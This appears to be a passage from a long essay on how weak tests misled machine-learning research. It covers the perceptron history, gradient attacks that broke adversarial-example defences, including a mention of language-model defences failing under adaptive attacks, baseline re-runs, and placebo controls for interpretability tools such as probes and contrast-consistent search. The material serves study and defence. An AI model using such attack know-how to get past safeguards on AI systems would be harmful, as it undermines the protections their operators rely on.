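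Block was right that the proofs didn't cover deeper networks, but he had little evidence that those networks would work, and he admitted that research on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult. He hoped that success with simple networks would carry over to complicated ones. This turned out to be correct, although he could have been accused of what Dreyfus later called the first-step fallacy.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, agreed that the book had demonstrated much less than its readers believed. He and Minsky had picked a machine simple enough for rigorous mathematics, and even then some of their conjectures took years to prove or refute. He saw the work as a way to understand which tasks suited which machines, and noted that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do. But he admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop funding for practical uses of neural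 networks that he considered misguided.

Papert was writing after neural networks had become popular again, when he had good reason to play down the book's role in their earlier decline. Minsky had been less modest in an interview published in 1981, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

### Did the book cause the decline?

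The dates in Olazaran's thesis make Minsky's claim doubtful. Bernard Widrow, who led one of the main neural network groups, had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems several years before the book appeared. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. The book's publication can't have caused these moves, because they happened first. But its main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have influenced researchers and funders before publication.

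Money was also already short. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his agency's grants were around $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. American science funding overall grew more slowly from about 1965, and funders wanted faster practical results.

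Hardware favoured symbolic AI as well. Early neural networks were mostly analogue machines, with weights that varied continuously, while digital computers were improving quickly. Digital computers handled one instruction at a time, which suited symbolic programs but not networks of many units working in parallel.

Nils Nilsson, who worked on the Stanford institute's robot Shakey, said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the main reason was instead that nobody could work out how to train networks with several layers. This explanation fits the evidence best, because it accounts for why groups with different funders and different machines all ran into trouble before the book came out. The book probably did more to keep people away afterwards than to drive them out.

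The decline was specific to neural networks. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, describes an AI community that grew steadily through the 1970s. A few researchers kept working on neural networks, more of them in Europe than before. But most of the field, like the researchers in Zollman's simulations, had stopped collecting evidence on the option it had rejected.

In the 1980s a training method called back-propagation revived the approach. It works out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts all the weights. In an early demonstration, a tiny network learned XOR. Papert noted that this took 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle and wondered whether to be impressed that the network learned or dismayed that it learned so slowly. Even so, the judgement that deeper networks would be sterile was wrong.

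### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

By the 2010s deep networks could classify photographs well, but they were easy to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. In one common test, each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 may change by at most 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256. The original and changed images look the same to a person.

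The simplest gradient attack starts with the model's loss L, a number that is larger when the model's answer is worse. The gradient gives, for each colour value in the image, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased. The attacker then moves every value by the maximum amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack works because many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If a model's score changed by 0.1 for each unit of change in any one value, moving one value by 0.031 would shift the score by 0.0031, but moving all 3,072 by that amount in the right directions would shift it by about 9.5.

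The one-step attack is quick to run, so it was a natural first test for a defence. It is also weak, because the best direction can change as the input changes. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within the limit. An iterative attack with a hundred steps may break a defence that withstands the one-step attack.

Researchers had recognised this by 2018, and iterative attacks had become the standard test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences and mentioned only one whose inventors had relied on a single-step attack. That defence switched off parts of the network at random. Its accuracy fell to zero under a stronger attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. Most of the other inventors had used more steps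 and still overestimated their defences.

### Hiding the gradient

Even an iterative attack fails if the gradient is useless. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to the original image usually leaves the rounded one unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier itself hasn't changed and still makes the same mistakes. Because the rounded values stay close to the originals, the attacker can estimate the direction by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

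Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes the masking inevitable. A defence can also obscure the gradient by changing the image at random, so that each calculation gives a different direction, or by using a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

The nine defences came from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They were the ones that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the same limits that the inventors had set. Three of the seven show the size of the errors:

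| Defence | What obscured the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Each colour value became a string of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | The image changed at random each time | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long clean-up computation ran before the classifier | 46% | 9% |

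The other two defences used only adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the modest claims made for either. The better defence kept 47% accuracy under attack, on a task where an undefended model scored about 95% on ordinary images.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust. In the same comparison, a model with adversarial training alone scored about 50%, while one that also had the encoding scored 30%. The second model had trained on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

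In their own results, adversarial examples built for a different model cut the accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the full-access attack was evidently not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs of a faulty attack, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed. Simple attacks are therefore still useful for checking complicated ones, even though surviving them is little evidence that a defence works.

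### Adaptive evaluation

A weak attack is an easy test for a defence, much as an obvious planted fault is for a detection method. Athalye and colleagues recommend testing a defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They also suggest counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the model scores 50% against either one, but an attacker who can try both will always succeed.

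This advice wasn't new. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that adaptive attackers could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper that reviews the history of these defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

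The new norm did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their inventors' adaptive tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the original claim. Some inventors had reused an attack that someone else had designed for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but Tramèr's team had tailored each one to a particular defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13, so a fixed checklist can't replace understanding each defence.

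The 13 defences were examples of different ideas, not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that some of the underlying ideas may have merit even though they were poorly tested. After wrongly accepting these defences, the field could make the opposite mistake by abandoning every idea behind them.

Researchers defending language models later repeated the error. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 such defences. The original papers had reported failure rates near zero for most of them, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

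### What better tests might have changed

In both histories, a simple test came before the field went in the wrong direction. This doesn't show that the field would have done better without the test, because we can't observe what would have happened if Minsky and Papert had studied something else in the 1960s.

Neural networks might have stalled anyway. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for Rosenblatt's early funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* similarly argued that building neural networks 20 years earlier would have required an unaffordable amount of silicon.

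Limited hardware explains the lack of useful products better than it explains the lack of a training method. The network that learned XOR in the 1980s was small enough to run on a computer from the 1960s. More people working on the problem might have found back-propagation sooner, but several capable groups had already tried and failed to find a way to train deeper networks, and Denicoff doubted that more money would necessarily have helped.

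Better tests of image defences would have prevented many false claims, but they might not have produced secure classifiers any faster. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that there was still no satisfactory defence in 2026, years after adaptive testing became common. Adversarial training still withstands strong attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and becomes harder to use as models grow.

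The false positive was much quicker to correct. Athalye and colleagues published their attacks in the same year as the defences, while the verdict on neural networks lasted into the 1980s. The attackers could test defences that already existed, and breaking even one was a publishable result. Anyone who wanted to overturn the verdict on neural networks first had to invent a training method that others had failed to find.

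Two famous cases also can't show how often simple tests mislead. Historians write about perceptrons because neural networks came back. If a simple test leads researchers to abandon a bad idea, few people will study the episode, and if the idea was good but nobody revives it, there may be no record of the mistake.

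## Re-running published machine learning against well-tuned baselines

The researchers who broke the image defences tested other people's published work under harder conditions. Others have tested claims of progress elsewhere in machine learning in a similar way. They give an older, simpler method the same data as a set of recent methods, tune it properly, and check whether the recent methods still perform better.

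*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) describes two ways to run such a study. Researchers can move every method into one common framework, which shows how the methods rank against each other. Or they can keep each paper's own code, data and measure of success and add the simple baselines, which shows whether the published claim holds under the paper's original conditions.

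In either case, researchers usually tune with an automatic search, which tries some settings and uses the results to pick the next ones. The search scores each setting on validation data, which are examples kept apart from both the training data and the final test. Choosing settings by their final test scores inflates the result, because some settings will suit those particular examples by luck.

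### Recommender systems

By the late 2010s, neural networks dominated research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles to users, and new papers regularly reported improvements. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers on neural methods from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort.

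They compared the seven neural methods with simpler ones such as nearest neighbours, which recommends items that people with similar histories chose. They tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset, and used the best settings from the original papers for the neural methods. Six of the seven often lost to a simple method. The seventh beat the simplest methods by 10–20%, but its lead over a well-tuned linear model from 2011 was at most 5% and disappeared on some measures.

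Some of the failures were severe. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The original paper had not included this baseline. Another method found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method, but only on the train-test split its inventors had published. That split did not look random, because popular films were far too common in the test set. On a new random split, the method did no better than recommending the most popular films.

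Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues called this "phantom progress", and their study suggests that it spreads when later papers use a weak method as a baseline. Several papers had tried to beat neural collaborative filtering, one of the seven methods, which lost to nearest neighbours on one dataset and to a linear model on the other. Beating it was therefore weak evidence of progress. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer follow-up, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

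In response, the main recommender systems conference opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020, which grew from two papers that year to 22 in 2025. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) conclude that the track made research more transparent, but that most of its papers still relied on the same few datasets and methods.

New neural methods continued to lose to simpler ones. Shehzad and colleagues examined models designed to infer a shopper's intentions. They could run the code from five of 13 papers, almost the same share as in 2019, and each of the five models lost to at least one traditional method. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined four models that use a technique from image generators and found that well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat the results in the original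 papers. Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach worked on all four of these re-runs, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, though another group had reached the same conclusion about one of the five intention models.

### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to represent images as points, with similar images close together, so that a photo search can return the nearest ones. An old way to do this is the triplet loss:

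loss = max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m)

Here d₁ is the distance from an image to another of the same kind, d₂ is the distance from that first image to one of a different kind, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when d₂ is at least d₁ + m. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images instead.

Papers from the late 2010s often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced much of this gain to poor implementations of the old methods. An influential 2016 paper had used only half as many pairs as there were images in each training batch, so a batch of 32 gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

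The networks differed too. One widely cited paper used ResNet50 and compared its method with others built on the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found the right match for 48.7% of images in a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Most papers had also tuned their methods on the test set.

Musgrave and colleagues re-ran 14 methods with the same network, used the same automatic search to find each method's best settings, and trained each method ten times with those settings. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top result was correct.

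| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Triplet loss | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

The newer methods did improve results by three or four percentage points on two of the datasets, but that is far less than doubling them.

Later researchers only partly adopted the stricter procedure. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reports results under the field's usual settings first and adds the stricter test as an extra. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) includes re-runs of several competitors under the stricter procedure but leaves a full check of recent methods to future work. The old methods are still in use. *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven losses on five datasets and recommended the triplet loss and one other for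 telling very similar items apart.

### Domain generalisation

An image classifier trained on photographs may fail on sketches. Domain generalisation is the attempt to prevent this by training on several kinds of image, or domains, so that the classifier works on one it has never seen. Researchers had spent a decade inventing special algorithms for it. The simple alternative is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training images and minimises the average error regardless of domain.

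*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared empirical risk minimization (ERM) with eight algorithms designed for domain generalization, using seven datasets. Every algorithm got 20 random hyperparameter settings for each test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, and the best of the other algorithms averaged 67.2%.

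ERM also beat the best published result on each of four datasets. On one that mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. This second comparison was unequal because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers and altered the training images more heavily. They accept that the older algorithms might also improve with the same changes.

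In one dataset of coloured digits, colour is a misleading clue because its link to the label changes from one domain to the next. When the researchers chose settings using images from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm designed to ignore such clues, scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, as a real user would have to, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. Invariant risk minimisation could outperform ERM on this dataset, but nobody knew how to find the right settings without using the test domain.

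Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm incomplete if it has no procedure for choosing its settings, but they say it may still be a useful stepping stone in a research agenda. A team that looked only at the fair comparison might have dropped a workable idea whose problem was the choice of settings.

Of the three fields, this one changed its testing practices the most. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their code as the DomainBed test suite, which later papers routinely use. For instance, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) gives every method the same tuning budget and never uses the test domain to choose settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends the approach to nine methods that combine several kinds of input.

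Researchers still dispute whether special algorithms now beat ERM. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits two later methods, SWAD and MIRO, with new records on DomainBed. But *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a 2025 finding that ERM with more tuning outperformed all the recent record holders. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a comparison on four datasets in which the best special algorithm on the usual network averaged 61.9%, against 59.8% for ERM. ERM on a newer type of network also averaged 61.9%, so switching networks raised the average as much as switching to the best algorithm.

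*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports larger gains, of 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points on three datasets. The experiment kept most of the network fixed so that any difference would come from the algorithm, but this also kept accuracy low. ERM scored 62.2% on the dataset where it had reached 85.7% in 2020, so the gains might not hold up under full training.

### Why equal settings are not equal tuning

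Unequal tuning can create false progress even when researchers mean to be fair. In one of the papers that Shehzad and colleagues re-ran, the inventors had fixed an important setting at 64 for every method "for a fair comparison", but that value may work well for one method and poorly for another.

Language model developers have long used an algorithm called AdamW to adjust a model's weights during training, and many papers have claimed that a new algorithm trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took an AdamW recipe that several of those papers had used and tuned only the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which could account for all of a claimed doubling.

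They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals thoroughly. The best settings differed a lot. Weight decay, for example, worked best at about 0.6 for one rival and 0.1 for AdamW. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for the largest models in the study, with 1.2 billion weights, the fastest was only about 1.1 times as fast. The improvement was smaller than first reported, but still worth having when a training run costs millions of dollars.

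### Baselines built by an AI model

Re-runs are rare partly because they take months of skilled work. Ellington and colleagues tested whether an AI model could build the baselines instead. Their 36 tasks came from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had introduced a deep learning method (a neural network with many layers) for a scientific problem, such as predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

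For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs without their answers. It could write one script and run it once, for up to 30 minutes, on four ordinary processors with no internet access and no previously trained models. The team repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

Across the 36 tasks, simple baselines achieved a median of 95.5% of the published method's gain over a trivial predictor, a measure called simple baseline strength. They matched or beat the deep learning method on 12 tasks. Mean strength was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks scored below 50%. All six supplied raw data, such as genetic sequences or atomic positions, instead of ready-made features, but the baselines did well on several other tasks with raw data.

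The medians exclude 23 of the 180 attempts, which crashed before producing any predictions. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the overall median. The exclusions matter more for the medians of individual tasks, one of which is based on a single successful attempt.

A more serious concern is that the baselines may not have been simple. The instructions were to build "a reasonable baseline model", and only the limits on time and equipment kept it modest. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and 85 used boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The study therefore shows that half an hour of computing on ordinary processors could match the published result, but not that deep learning was unnecessary on the 12 tasks.

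The model also had access to documentation that gave the published score for at least 23 of the tasks. Knowing that score doesn't reveal the test answers, and an audit found no sign that any script in the main experiment had used it. When the team withheld the documentation in a side experiment, the results held up on three of the four tasks shared with the main experiment. On the fourth, which involved reading finger movements from nerve signals, strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The documentation had said to build a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and without that advice the baseline was poor. An automatic baseline can therefore fail because it lacks one piece of expert knowledge, and a careless reader would take the failure as evidence for the complex method.

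Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with the published scores and did not re-run the deep learning methods. For 13 tasks, the published score came from a study that used several data splits, but they tested the baseline on only one of those splits, so small differences on those tasks mean little. Claude's training data may also have included some of the papers or datasets.

On a task of predicting the energies of carbon chains, a simple method could have a high strength and still be much less accurate than the deep learning method. The trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the deep learning method's was 0.254. A simple method with a strength of 95% would have an error of about 0.80, more than three times the deep learning method's.

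### What a re-run can't settle

A re-run can only include methods with working code, which meant seven of 18 papers in the first recommender study. The other 11 could have been better or worse. The new method can also be put at a disadvantage in a re-run, as the old one was in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues trained everything on batches of 32 images, and a method called FastAP came near the bottom. With batches of 256, it performed about as well as the rest. Two careful re-runs can also disagree. Wen and colleagues found that an algorithm called Muon was faster than one called Mars, and another team found the reverse at about the same time. Wen's team attributes this largely to batch size, which depended on how much hardware each team had.

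Methods that perform equally well in one experiment may also differ when there is more training data. In the study by Wen and colleagues, Muon was consistently the best algorithm when models trained on a modest amount of text for their size, but Soap and Kron overtook it with eight times as much text. Muon is also a new method, so this doesn't show an old baseline losing its lead, but a team that tested only the smaller amount of text would have ranked Soap and Kron too low. A new method's advantage can also shrink with scale, as the advantage over AdamW did in larger models, so a result on a small model is weak evidence either for or against a new method.

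Algorithms sometimes tie because the test is flawed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wondered whether we should expect a network trained only on realistic photographs to recognise cartoons. If the training images lack the necessary information, every algorithm will fail in much the same way, and the comparison can't show which would do better on a more sensible problem.

Finally, a study may have a purpose other than accuracy. A biologist might prefer a model that reveals which part of a gene matters, even if a cruder one predicts slightly better. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that matching a method's accuracy doesn't assess its scientific insight, though they consider accuracy the foundation for any insight drawn from the method. Musgrave and colleagues argue that when researchers explain why their method is more accurate, the explanation must be wrong if the gain doesn't exist. That objection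 is decisive when the explanation depends on the gain, but much weaker against a study that never claimed one. Researchers would have to judge such a study by whether its account of the model or the data is true.

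## Placebo controls: what a method scores when it has learned nothing

Re-runs work well for film recommendations and photo classifiers because those tasks have right answers. Interpretability research, which studies how AI models work inside, usually has no known answers to check against. If two methods give different explanations of why a network labelled a photograph "bird", nobody knows the true one. One method may still beat the other on some measure of quality, such as how sensible its output looks, even when both describe the photograph rather than the network.

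In a placebo control, researchers test a method after making sure that some part of the setup has learned nothing. They can replace the weights of the model under study with random numbers, shuffle the labels it trains on, or randomise part of the tool that examines it. If the score hardly changes, it can't be measuring what that part learned. Drug trials use sugar pills for the same reason, since some patients recover without any medicine.

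### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer. The simplest kind plots the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class such as "bird" and x is the image. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two placebo tests on several saliency methods. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

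Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps for a fully random network as for a trained one, so its maps couldn't help an engineer work out why a particular network makes mistakes. Guided backpropagation was about four years old by then, and researchers had already used it in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound scans.

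The maps had looked convincing because people expect an explanation of "bird" to show the outline of a bird, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained model. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image had a related problem. The bird remained visible after Adebayo's team had randomised many blocks, because an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. But a numerical comparison showed that the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost their connection to the original map almost at once, a change that people could easily miss by eye.

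*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of this control depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. When the study used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Anyone who had dropped the method because of the 2018 result might have wrongly rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues had described their tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

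### Control tasks for probes

When a probe predicts a property accurately from a model's activations, the activations may represent that property, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated the two with a task that only the probe could have learned. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same throughout. If "cat" drew the label for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. These labels follow no grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

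selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

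Hewitt and Liang also ran a different placebo, in which they passed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. The gap in selectivity suggests that the untrained network made each word easy to identify, so the probe could memorise the word's usual label. Words were harder to identify in the trained layer, and the probe did equally well there, so it was probably using information about grammar. A researcher who saw only the accuracies might miss this and conclude that the trained layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

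Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, whereas in a control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy is memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments had pointed the opposite way. The random labels were supposed to be absent from the activations, but a probe can look up a word's label using activations that identify the word.

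The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when a probe has low selectivity, researchers can't tell why it succeeded. The property may still be present.

A control is more informative when researchers design it around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, a difference that position alone can't explain.

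### Contrast-consistent search

Probes need labelled examples, which is a problem if the aim is to find out what an AI knows and people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, so that the texts don't differ merely because of their last word. A linear probe then converts the activations into a probability that each text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

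loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, but the second term would then add 0.25 to the loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment so that they gave each answer equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues filled the prompt with wrong answers to mislead one of the models, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This first experiment was encouraging for researchers who hoped to read an AI's knowledge even when its answers were false.

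The argument for CCS was that truth is consistent in ways that few other features are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe ignores which answer is correct.

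A second theorem shows that for any CCS probe, there is another with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers. Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to compute the parity of a word count from real activations, and training might never find such a probe.

Farquhar's team took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each at random. The CCS probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many runs it separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt included a fictional expert's opinion of the film, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's.

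Other results were less clear-cut. A model further trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the expert repeated the opinion emphatically. In another test, the prompt explained that a character always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers, but two simpler methods mostly identified the correct topic.

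The distractions were artificial, and ordinary data may contain nothing as prominent as "Banana". But someone using CCS to learn what an AI knows would have no answer key to check whether the method had found knowledge or something else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points to an unstated assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left after CCS removes the one between "Yes" and "No".

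Burns and colleagues compared CCS with direct questions and with labelled training, but not with a placebo. Farquhar and colleagues included one that Fabien Roger had used earlier in 2023, a probe with random weights and no training. On some easy datasets such probes average about 75% accuracy, well above the 50% one might expect, partly because of the scoring method. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, and a probe that was right 25% of the time counted as 75% accurate. The models also seem to represent truth so prominently on these datasets that many random directions pick up some of it.

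CCS reached roughly 95% in such cases, so training cut the errors from about 25 per hundred to 5. But more than half of the gain over guessing, 25 points out of 45, was available without training. Roger also built many different probes with low loss and high accuracy, which makes it harder to say that any one of them represents the model's beliefs, though they may all sort statements in much the same way.

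The original paper already reported that principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, scored 70.1% on the same pairs of texts without using the loss function. Measured from the 50% that guessing would score, its simple baseline strength is 20.1 / 21.2, or 0.95. Most of the performance evidently came from comparing "Yes" and "No" texts, and little from the consistency rules that had made CCS seem special. Farquhar and colleagues think the pairs may still be useful for interpretability.

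### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by an automatic interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the explanation to predict where else the feature is active, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are.

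In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

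The score still carried some information, because a second control scored near chance. For that control, Heap's team kept the trained model but gave it new random numbers each time a word appeared, so "cat" looked different at every occurrence. This suggests that much of the interpretability comes from the text. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat" that "the word cat" explains very well.

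Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but in the random copies it stayed low. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained models, which the usual score did not show. But entropy can't replace that score, because the features in the noise control also had high entropy.

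The placebo result also depended on model size. Random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low, and in earlier research on one-layer models, the score had separated trained models from random ones effectively. A team that piloted this placebo on a small model might have concluded that the score was sound, then relied on it for larger models, where it worked less well.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

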